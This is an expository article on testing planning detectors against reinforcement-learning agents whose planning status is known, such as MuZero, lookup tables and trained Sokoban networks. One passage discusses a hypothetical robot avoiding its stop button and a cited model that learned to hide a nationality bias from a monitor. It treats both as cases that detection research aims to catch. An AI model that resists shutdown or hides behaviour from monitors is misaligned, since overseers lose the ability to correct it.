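# Validating planning detectors on agents with known planning architectures

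## What a planning detector claims, and why it must be tested on known cases

A planning detector is a test that gives a verdict or score on whether a trained artificial agent chooses its actions by considering possible futures. Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines the agent's action from its current situation. A policy can be a short table that anyone can read, but it can also be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell how such a network chooses an action by looking at those numbers.

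Two agents with equally good policies may choose their moves in different ways. One may work out where each option leads before it acts, while the other may react because training has tied the right move to situations of that kind. A planning detector's output is a claim about this inner process, so a high score in the game cannot confirm it.

### Three conditions for planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Researchers call this decision-time planning. Bush and colleagues use "planning" to mean only this, and their convention is worth keeping.

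Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required the agent to consult an explicit world model, a component that predicts what follows from an action, as the game-playing program MuZero does when it searches before each move. Bush and colleagues required only that the agent predict consequences somehow, so they could test for planning in a network that has no such component. That brings their definition close to those of classical AI and neuroscience, but makes it harder to decide whether an agent plans. If the network has no explicit world model, an observer can't simply find one in the program and has to infer prediction from the network's inner workings, and people can disagree about what counts as prediction.

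An agent can also meet some of these conditions but not others. If it draws up a route through a maze but never checks whether the route runs into a wall, it fails the condition on evaluation. It fails the condition on influence if it draws up and checks a route but then moves by fixed habit. Finding a route somewhere inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the agent plans.

Background planning falls outside the definition. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent typically runs its model forward from that state, estimates the value of what it finds, picks an action and discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve stored values for many states,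 often long before it reaches them, and then needs only a quick query to act. An agent could therefore go through millions of simulated futures in training and consider none of them when it acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction and classifies MuZero as a decision-time planner.

An agent can also behave well over the long range without planning. Reinforcement learning commonly trains an agent to estimate the total reward it can expect from a state onwards. Because training has already built later rewards into these estimates, an agent that follows them will give up a small reward now for a larger one later, even if nothing in it represents the later event when it chooses.

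In model-based reinforcement learning, the designers give the agent a world model, or have it learn one, and use the model for planning of either kind. In model-free learning, the agent improves directly from the rewards of actions it has tried. These terms can be confusing because an agent is called model-free when its designers left out a world model, whatever its network has learned to do. Bush and colleagues set out to examine what such a network had learned.

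### Looking inside a network

Such an examination uses the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an observation to an action. Activations change with every observation, while the network's learned weights stay fixed after training. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the agent will later step onto a given square. The common linear probe multiplies the activations g by a learned vector w for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that keeping probes simple avoids trivial results. A large enough probe could work out the answer for itself from raw information, so we would learn little about the network from its success.

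An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations. The researcher might add the probe's vector for "step left here" to g, run the network from the altered state, and see whether the agent goes left. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, for a network that predicts legal moves in a board game, that probes mainly show that information is present, while interventions mainly show that behaviour depends on it.

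### Sokoban

Much of the evidence on learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Bush and colleagues used an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks the way, in which case neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and if that corner is not a target, the level is unsolvable.

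The agent loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and gains 10 for completing the level. These rewards can lead it to make a mistake it can't undo. In one set of levels that Bush and colleagues built, a target with a box beside it lies at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. To complete the level, the agent has to push the near box out of the way first.

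An agent might solve such a level by planning, or by following a learned rule of thumb such as keeping corridor entrances clear. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a model-free network that runs several rounds of internal computation per move. It plays Sokoban well, and earlier work had found that it plays better when given extra time to compute before its first move. Bush and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether the agent planned or relied on complex learned heuristics. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes one rival explanation, in which the agent looks up action sequences that led to good outcomes before.

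### Three agents in one maze

A much smaller, invented case isolates the difficulty. Three agents have to reach the exit of a maze with 40 other squares, six of which are junctions.

- Agent A carries a map. Before every move it searches the routes from its square to the exit, compares their lengths and takes the first step of the shortest, with a fixed rule for ties.
- Agent B has a table with 40 entries. Its maker placed A on each square in turn, noted A's move and wrote it down. B looks up its square and makes the move.
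- Agent C searches as A does at the six junctions and uses B's table on the other 34 squares.

Agent A plans at every move, B never plans, and C plans on six squares out of 40, yet all three take the same action π(s) on every square s. They walk the same path from any starting square, so any record of squares and moves is equally probable under all three, and recording more walks cannot help tell them apart.

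A detector that uses only ordinary behaviour therefore cannot tell A from B better than chance. Suppose it returns "planning" for A with probability p. It receives the same input from B, so it also returns "planning" for B with probability p. It misses the planning in A with probability 1 − p and wrongly reports planning in B with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

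An investigator needs more than the ordinary record to tell the agents apart. Reading the three programs would be enough. Timing the moves might also work, unless B's maker has added a delay. If the investigator blocked a passage and marked the block on the map, A would search for a detour, while B would follow its table into the new wall.

A network can be reactive without storing a table, so the objection that B is an artefact of a tiny maze counts only against pure memorisation. In a Sokoban level with 40 open squares, four identical boxes and one agent can stand in about 3.3 million arrangements, and the agent faces many different levels. No one would write out that table, so success on unfamiliar levels is evidence against pure memorisation. But a network can compress its experience into rules that cover situations it has never encountered, and the size of the game does not exclude a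 large stock of such rules.

Researchers studying animal behaviour have run into this problem with the two-step task, a standard test for telling model-based from model-free learning. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated agents of known design on this task. The subject makes a first choice, which usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other, and then may receive a reward. A simple model-free learner tends to repeat whatever choice came before a reward. A model-based learner tends to switch if the reward followed a rare transition, because the other choice is the usual way to that state. Experimenters look for this interaction between transition and reward as a sign of model-based control.

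On the original task, the test separated the two simulated learners. Akam and colleagues then tried a simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options. In that version, a model-free agent built to ignore transitions still showed the interaction, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A known correction to the analysis removed this false positive, but not a second one, from a model-free agent that treated the place and outcome of the last trial as a cue and had learned a fixed response to each combination. Akam and colleagues could identify both results as errors because they had programmed the agents. Model-based learning on this task is simpler than planning in Sokoban, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows how a respected test can fail unnoticed.

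### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no detector applied to an agent of known status can produce four results.

| | Verdict: planning | Verdict: not planning |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| The agent does not plan | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection |

The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of agents that do not plan. The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of agents that do. Suppose we run a detector on 20 planners and 20 reactive agents, and it labels 18 of the planners and five of the reactive agents as planning. Its false-negative rate is 2/20, or 10 per cent, and its false-positive rate is 5/20, or 25 per cent. The overall accuracy, 33 out of 40, does not show this difference. Both rates are rough with so few agents, so a report should give a confidence interval for each.

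Agent C shows why evaluators have to choose the unit of counting beforehand. It is defensible to label C as a whole "planning", and Alver and Precup likewise class any algorithm that does some planning when it acts as decision-time planning. But if each decision is counted separately, applying that label to all 40 squares gives six hits and 34 false alarms.

### Plan or reflex

The two errors have different consequences when the behaviour is resistance to human control. A warehouse robot, for example, might leave the room whenever an operator walks towards its stop button. It may leave because it predicts that a shutdown would prevent it from delivering parcels. Or it may have happened to be elsewhere during the training runs that lasted longest and earned the most reward, so training strengthened the habit of leaving.

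Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, analyse the same ambiguity in deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no idea of what its owner believes. They also discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have planned to hide its bias from the monitor or acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues expected a reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but held that it would take further investigation to find out.

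If a detector misses a planner, the overseers will probably treat its behaviour as a bad habit and train it away. The robot then stops leaving the room, but if it still predicts that shutdown would reduce its reward, it can look for another way to prevent shutdown, perhaps one that nobody is watching for. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure a fault such as flattery and reduce it by ordinary training, whereas a strategically deceptive model might work to subvert those methods.

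A false alarm may instead lead overseers to withdraw or confine a system that some retraining would have repaired, and researchers to report strategic resistance to shutdown where there was only a conditioned response. After enough false alarms, operators are likely to discount a true one. Even when a detector correctly finds no planning, that does not show the system is safe, since people still cannot stop a robot that dodges its stop button by reflex.

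### Why the cases must be known

To count either error, someone has to know the right answer independently of the detector. Smith and colleagues argue that research on deception has too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Labels are easier to get in research on planning, because an engineer can write one program that searches before it moves and another that only looks up its moves in a table, then label each from its code.

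Testing on known cases is urgent because methods for interpreting neural networks can produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses flagged regions of its brain as predictive of social emotions. According to the paper, probing and even causal analysis can yield plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes. An untrained network is the easiest negative case for a planning detector. Agent B is a much harder one because it makes every move that a planner would make.

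Hand-written agents, such as a search loop or a lookup table, look nothing like a trained network on the inside, and most probes would have no activations to read in them. A detector meant for networks therefore needs reference agents that contain trained networks but were built in a way that makes it certain whether they plan.

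## How explicit planners work, and what is known about their insides

DeepMind's MuZero meets both requirements because it contains trained networks and its code runs a search before every move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. It matched a superhuman program at the board games and set a record on Atari.

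### One MuZero decision

MuZero's model consists of three functions, each a neural network.

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which gives each action a probability, and a value v, which estimates the reward still to come: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

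The superscript k counts imagined steps, so s³ is the predicted hidden state after three actions that MuZero has not taken. In training, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the model five steps forward along recorded games and adjusted all three functions to fit the recorded rewards, values and policies. This procedure does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

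To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined futures from the present state. Each node holds a hidden state. For each action a leading out of a node s, the program stores the number of times N(s, a) that the search has tried it, the average return Q(s, a) that followed, and the probability P(s, a) that f gave it, known as the prior. One simulation is one trip down the tree from the root. At every node, the trip follows the action with the highest score:

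score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Here N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any action from s, and the constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Q raises the score of actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours actions with a high prior, and it shrinks each time the search tries the action, so the search eventually tries neglected actions too.

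When the trip reaches an untried action, g computes a new hidden state, f computes its policy and value, and the tree gains a node. The program then works back towards the root, a step known as the backup. For the action taken at depth k on a path that ended at depth l, it computes the return

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

where γ is a discount on later rewards. It replaces Q with (N·Q + G) / (N + 1) and adds 1 to N.

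Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at the root with probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the action's visit count and T is a temperature. At T = 1, each action's probability equals its share of the visits. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most visited action approaches 1.

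### A search with five simulations

Suppose an agent stands at the entrance to the Sokoban corridor described earlier. To keep the arithmetic short, assume it can only "push", which seals the corridor, or "clear", which starts to move the box out of the way. Its only reward is 1 for completing the level, with no discount, so a value is an estimated chance of completing the level. The policy network gives push a prior of 0.6 and clear 0.4. The numbers are invented, ties go to the action with the higher prior, and the example leaves out the random noise that MuZero adds to the root priors and its rescaling of Q.

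| Simulation | Score of push | Score of clear | Path followed | Value of new node | Push: visits, average | Clear: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | push | 0.40 | 1, 0.40 | 0, none |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | push, step | 0.20 | 2, 0.30 | 0, none |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | clear | 0.70 | 2, 0.30 | 1, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.13 | clear, step | 0.90 | 2, 0.30 | 2, 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | clear, step, step | 0.95 | 2, 0.30 | 3, 0.85 |

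The search starts with push because it has the higher prior. One step further on, the estimated chance of completing the level drops from 0.40 to 0.20, which lowers the average for push to 0.30. In simulation 3, push scores 0.30 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 × 1.25 = 0.65 and clear scores 0.4 × √2 × 1.25 = 0.71, so the search tries clear and keeps choosing it.

The search ends with three visits to clear and two to push. At a temperature near 0, the agent therefore clears the box, even though its policy network gives push the higher probability. At T = 0.25, the lowest temperature that Schrittwieser and colleagues used in Atari training, the probability of clear is 3⁴ / (3⁴ + 2⁴), or 84 per cent.

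The computer's memory now holds a plan that a programmer can print: clear, step, step, with the model's predicted values of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. It also holds the rejected alternative that begins with push. Each of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning corresponds to a part of the program. The paths are plans, the program evaluates them using predicted rewards and values, and it chooses a move using visit counts that reflect those evaluations.

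The search tree is stored as ordinary program data, not in any network's activations. A probe can read the hidden state at one node, but not the visit counts or the links between nodes unless the investigator supplies them.

### AlphaZero and Thinker

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, runs a very similar search but is given the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways it uses them: to compute the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves throughout the tree, and to stop where the game is over. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game. Checking a detector is easier on AlphaZero because every node in its tree is a real board position that doesn't need to be decoded.

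Thinker, which Stephen Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a learned world model but no fixed search procedure. Before each real move, it takes a number of imagined steps in the model, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose both the imagined steps and the real moves. Its code guarantees that it runs the model, but testing is needed to show whether it has learned to use the results well, so its label as a planner is slightly weaker than MuZero's.

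Evaluators who want more variety can use MuZero's successors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists versions for environments with chance events, for complicated sets of actions and for learning from stored data.

### What the learned model gets right and wrong

MuZero's code ensures that the agent computes predictions before it moves, but only training can make them accurate. If the predictions were useless, it might be wrong to say that the agent evaluates its plans.

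De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They limited the hidden state to four numbers so that they could plot it, and drew one successful run as two curves. For one curve, they passed every real observation through h. For the other, they passed only the first observation through h and then applied g repeatedly, using the actions the agent had actually taken. The two curves ran through different regions of the hidden space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments. MuZero's training objective has no term that would keep the curves close.

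The predictions could still be correct despite this drift, since f may extract correct values from both regions. But a probe trained on encoded observations may fail on imagined states because the two kinds of state have different formats, and an investigator could mistake that failure for a lack of foresight. De Vries and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the training objective to pull the two kinds of state together.

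*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) directly measured the accuracy of the model's predictions. The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the sequence would actually earn with the total the model predicted. For action sequences the agent itself would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones.

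He et al. tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model has trouble discovering that an unfamiliar course of action is good.

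He and colleagues then removed the policy network's guidance from the search by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value estimates at the ends of paths with random play in the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy network's priors, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than search in a perfect model did. It brought no improvement in Breakout. The priors appear to keep the search on paths where the model is fairly accurate. The full MuZero agents, which kept their value estimates, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training, so MuZero's planning is useful even though these results show limits on what it can discover.

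The dynamics function causes only part of the problem. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search that ignored the priors. Performance collapsed, even with the real game simulator in place of the learned model. They concluded that the value estimates are unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes.

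Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, asked how MuZero can play so well with a flawed model. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, along with a decoder network that reconstructs the observation from the hidden state. In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined steps but blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, the decoded images often left out small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, and stopped matching the real game after about five steps, which is as far as the model was run forward during training.

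Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree from a Gomoku game. Legal positions were clear when decoded, but impossible ones, where a stone was placed on an occupied point or after the game was won, were blurred. The impossible branches did little harm because the value estimates remained accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of a game.

Their explanation for MuZero's strength is that averaging offsets errors. Suppose the i-th visit to a branch returns the value μ + δᵢ, where μ is the correct value and δᵢ is an error. The search uses the mean of these values, which is μ plus the average error. If the errors fall on both sides of zero, their average can shrink even while individual errors grow with depth. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 successive states reduced the error considerably. In Pong, the error stayed within bounds, but averaging made no difference because the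 estimates were consistently off in the same direction. The explanation therefore depends on the empirical assumption that errors fall on both sides of zero, which does not hold in every game.

This correction applies to values and leaves the imagined states blurred, so a detector that compares imagined positions with real ones may score MuZero poorly even when its search is working well. The decoded pictures may also make the hidden states look more readable than they are in an ordinary MuZero, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the rest of the agent, which pushes the hidden states towards a readable form. Joint training hardly reduced playing strength.

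MuZero still counts as a planner despite these findings, because the definition only requires an agent to predict consequences, however inaccurately. But a detector that looks for accurate predictions is likely to find them only for a few steps ahead, along paths that the agent might well take.

### Playing without search

It is harder to assume that the search influences the agent's actions. MuZero's policy network is trained to match the search's choices, so it gradually learns to recommend the same actions without searching. The better it learns this, the less the search changes its recommendations.

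Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero's performance depends on search at test time. They trained one version of MuZero with search throughout, then took its actions at test time directly from the policy network. The table gives median scores over ten training runs. In the last column, 0 is the score of an untrained agent and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

| Task | With search | Without search at test time | Relative score |
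|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 886 | 840 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 788 | 692 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (levels solved) | 97% | 85% | 88.1 |
| 9×9 Go (wins against the program Pachi) | 72% | 40% | 55.5 |

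The median relative score was 90.3. Only Acrobot and Go depended heavily on search at test time. In a separate test on finished agents, excluding Go, full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search.

Even these differences may overstate what search contributed. Without search, the agent sampled its actions from the policy network's probabilities. With search, it sampled them from the visit counts, at a temperature that Hamrick and colleagues lowered by 5 per cent every 5,000 training steps. By the end of the 300,000 steps of Sokoban training, the temperature had fallen to about 0.05 (0.95⁶⁰), so the agent almost always took the most visited action. One bad move can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, so some of the drop from 97 to 85 per cent may come from the extra randomness rather than the loss of search. The comparison would be fairer if the agent without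 search took the policy network's most probable action.

Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search in trained agents and found the same contrast between games. In Go, playing strength kept rising up to ten seconds of search per move, although the agent had trained with only about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the average score rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The Atari agents played well even with a single simulation, which means following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training.

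The choice of game therefore affects how useful MuZero is as a reference agent. In Hero, an agent can run 50 simulations before every move without scoring any better, so its play would give a detector almost nothing to find. Go is a much better source of decisions that depend on search.

For Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues implemented MuZero's dynamics function with a DRC, the same type of network in which Bush and colleagues looked for learned planning. If a detector found signs of a plan in this agent's activations, they could come from the explicit search, which calls the network at every imagined step, or from something the DRC had learned to do within a step. The label "planner" would be correct in either case, but possibly for the wrong reason.

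### Labelling single decisions

An evaluator who reads MuZero's code can be certain that the program plans. The code also shows that the program ran a search for any given move, but not whether the search changed that move. If the search returns the action that the policy network had already ranked first, it did not change the choice.

The evaluator can tell the two cases apart using data the program stores. At each move, it can compare the action with the highest prior at the root to the action with the most visits after the search. If they differ, the search changed the action. In the worked example, push has the highest prior and clear has the most visits, so the decision counts as changed. The evaluator should compare these top-ranked actions rather than the ones the agent played, because random sampling can create or hide a difference by chance.

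A search can move a lot of probability between actions without changing their order, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record such a shift. He and colleagues measured the distance between the policy network's probabilities and a smoothed version of the visit shares in two ways. One is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Without smoothing, the total variation in the example is (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) / 2 = 0.2.

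Game scores can't replace these labels. A search might change one move in 50 and solve a Sokoban level the agent would otherwise have failed, or change half the moves in an Atari game without affecting the score.

It seems best to count every searched decision as planned and to record separately whether the search changed the action. One could argue that unchanged decisions shouldn't count because they fail the condition on influence, but the search still evaluated alternatives and could have overruled the policy network if the values had come out differently.

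An evaluator should use the separate record to report one false-negative rate for decisions that the search changed and another for decisions it left unchanged. When the decision is unchanged, a detector that observes only the chosen moves has no trace of search to find, so a miss is weak evidence against it. A miss is stronger evidence against a detector that reads the activations during the search, because the program goes through the same kind of computation whether or not the decision changes.

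### The simulation budget as a dial

The number of simulations is set outside the network, so an evaluator can change it without retraining and use the same weights to produce agents that search not at all, a little or a lot. These agents share a training history and learned habits, which removes many of the differences that a detector could exploit when comparing two separately trained agents.

In the worked example, the search returns push with one, two or three simulations, ties with four, and returns clear with five. Planning therefore leaves the decision unchanged at three simulations and changes it at five. The evaluator can also find the smallest budget at which each decision switches and use it as a rough measure of how much search the decision needed. Larger budgets also let the search look further ahead. In Guei and colleagues' board games, 400 simulations corresponded to an average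 depth of about 15 moves, and more than 10,000 to about 30.

A larger simulation budget means more computation, but not always better planning. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the budget of trained agents to 625 simulations, the median score across tasks fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Performance improved with more search in Acrobot and Sokoban but worsened in Minipacman. Guei and colleagues also found that performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman declined once the budget reached thousands of simulations. A detector's score therefore need not rise with the budget, but if it stays exactly the same from no search to 800 simulations, the detector isn't responding to the search.

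Some detectors are bound to fail that check. MuZero computes the root state s⁰ from the observations before the search begins, so for a given observation, s⁰ is the same at every search budget. A probe that reads only s⁰ cannot distinguish the searching agent from the non-searching one, just as an observer of ordinary moves cannot distinguish agents A and B in the maze. To detect the search, the probe needs access to the hidden states that g produces during it.

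At a budget of zero, each action comes from one pass through h and f, with no search in the program. This agent's label as a negative case is less certain than the planner's label as a positive case, because its policy network learned from the results of millions of searches and may have learned to do some lookahead within a single pass. Reading the program cannot rule this out.

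## Reactive policies, hybrids and constructed networks, and how sure their labels are

The doubt about MuZero's policy network has a cause that affects other reference agents too. One piece of search code is enough to show that an agent plans, but showing that it doesn't plan requires ruling out search everywhere inside it. An evaluator needs reliably labeled agents of both kinds.

### Four grounds for a label

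The table ranks the possible grounds for a label from the most secure to the least.

| Ground | Label "planner" | Label "non-planner" |
|---|---|---|
| Program: someone reads the code | Secure if the code runs a search before it acts | Secure for a lookup table, doubtful if the code calls a large trained network |
| Construction: an engineer sets or trains the weights to carry out a chosen algorithm | Strong if the algorithm is a search | Strong if the algorithm is a fixed rule |
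| Reverse engineering: researchers work out the algorithm from weights that ordinary training produced | As good as the explanation is complete | Weaker, since a search could hide in the unexplained part |
| Behaviour: observers infer the process from the play | Weak | Weak |

Behavioural evidence comes last, although most suspicions of planning begin with it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC and measured planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and play better with more computation time. The DRC did all three, which is a good reason to examine its internals.

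Skill is a poor basis for labelling an agent a planner, because a network with no built-in planning procedure can outperform agents that have one. In the DRC paper's Sokoban results, after a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels and a plain convolutional network solved 92 per cent. I2A, an agent that runs a learned world model forward before it acts, solved 84 per cent (its developers had reported 90 per cent in a somewhat different set-up). ATreeC and the value iteration network, which both have planning procedures built into their structure, solved 57 and 56 per cent.

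Behavioural labels also distort the error rates that an evaluator measures with them. Suppose an invented panel has 50 planners and 50 reactive agents. A behavioural criterion labels all the planners correctly but also labels ten reactive agents as planners. The detector flags all the planners and ten reactive agents, so its true false-positive rate is 20 per cent. If the criterion and the detector mislabel the same ten agents, they agree on all 100 cases and the evaluator reports no errors.

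If the mistakes are unrelated, we would expect the detector to flag two of the ten mislabelled agents and eight of the other 40. The measured false-positive rate, 8/40, is then correct. But the eight mislabelled agents that the detector correctly rejected count as misses, so a detector that never misses a planner gets a measured false-negative rate of 8/60, or 13 per cent. Shared mistakes seem more likely, because whatever makes a reactive agent look far-sighted from outside may also put information about its future moves into its activations.

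For the same reason, an agent whose label is based on probe results cannot validate those probes. Bush and colleagues concluded that their DRC agent plans, partly because probes could decode its future moves from its activations. If an evaluator adds that agent to a panel as a known planner and runs the same probes on it, the result is bound to be positive, even if the probes respond to something other than planning. The agent could still help test a different detector that doesn't share the assumption behind the label, such as the assumption that a decodable future path is a plan.

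### Two easy non-planners

The non-planner with the most certain label is a lookup table such as agent B's. A small network that sees only part of the board is the next step towards realism.

A Sokoban policy without memory could take as input only the three-by-three block of squares centred on the player. The player stands on either plain floor or a target, and each of the other eight squares has five possible states (wall, floor, target, box, or box on a target). There are therefore 2 × 5⁸ = 781,250 possible inputs, few enough to list the policy's response to every one. More importantly, the square behind a neighbouring box is outside the block, so the input often doesn't show whether a push will succeed, let alone whether it will make the level unsolvable.

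This limit holds whatever the network has learned, so the label is very secure for any plan that involves pushing boxes. The limit no longer holds if the network has memory, because the agent could then walk around and piece together a map. A policy this limited will play badly, so a detector could separate it from MuZero by picking up on skill, or on how much of the board the activations represent, without responding to planning.

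### A feedforward network that may plan

Researchers who need a competent non-planner usually use a feedforward network, which passes each observation through its layers once and keeps no memory between moves. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) used one in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which compared how well future actions can be predicted from the internal states of different agents. They classed MuZero and Thinker as explicit planners, the DRC as an implicit planner, and a convolutional agent trained with IMPALA, a common model-free algorithm, as non-planning. They trained three copies of each agent for 25 million steps of play.

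They define a non-planning agent as one that has no learned world model, has no explicit planning algorithm, and shows no planning-like behaviour. They add that such agents typically do poorly in domains that call for planning. Their categories are meant to follow the training algorithm, but only architecture and behaviour distinguish the last two agents, since Guez and colleagues also trained the DRC with a version of IMPALA.

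Bush and colleagues then trained a ResNet, a feedforward network in which each block adds its result to its own input, to play Sokoban. It had 24 blocks and no memory, and was trained with IMPALA for 250 million transitions. They applied the procedure they had used on the DRC and reported preliminary evidence that the ResNet plans too, which makes it less certain that such networks should be labelled reactive.

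Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The box predictions improved from block to block until about the tenth, and the predictions of the agent's own movement until about the sixteenth. They suggest that the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the player has to move. In one level, the early blocks seemed to assign two boxes to the same target, and later blocks reassigned one of them to another target, apparently in response to the conflict. They also steered the agent by adding probe vectors to its activations.

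The evidence has weak points. Bush and colleagues show the decoded plans for four levels, and only two of those plans would have solved the level by the tenth block. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to steer the agent. Steering worked very well at the first block, although the probes read the plan more accurately at later blocks. Bush and colleagues guess that the network forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it afterwards. This would explain the mismatch, but it needs a separate test. The improvement in probe accuracy is also not specific to planning, because any deep network that computes a move in stages may hold more information about its behaviour after ten blocks than after one.

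Although the ResNet has no loops, it has enough layers for a long series of search steps within one move. Each block contains two convolutions, which update every square from a small patch around it, and an observation passes through 48 convolutions in total. Even if each one carries information only one square further, 48 are enough to cross an eight-by-eight board several times.

None of this shows that Chung, Niekum and Krueger mislabelled their own agent, which was a different network with a tenth of the training. The amount of training could matter a great deal. In experiments by Guez and colleagues, a large ResNet solved 14 per cent of Sokoban levels after 20 million steps and 96 per cent after a billion. If planning develops along with skill, the same architecture could reasonably be labelled a non-planner early in training and an implicit planner later. But the ResNet result does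 mean that being feedforward, convolutional or trained with IMPALA is not grounds for calling an agent reactive.

Justifying the label by running the probes on the agent from 2024, and keeping it as a negative case if they find nothing, would bring back the circularity. If the evaluator removes every non-planner that sets off the probes, the false-positive rate on the remaining panel will be zero, however bad the probes are.

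Among these agents, the more realistic ones have less certain labels. The table has a certain label but resembles no trained network, the window policy has a nearly certain label but plays badly, and the deep network plays well but has a label that nobody can guarantee. It seems best to report results on such deep networks separately, as cases of unknown status, so that their doubtful labels don't affect the false-positive rate.

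### Students of a planner

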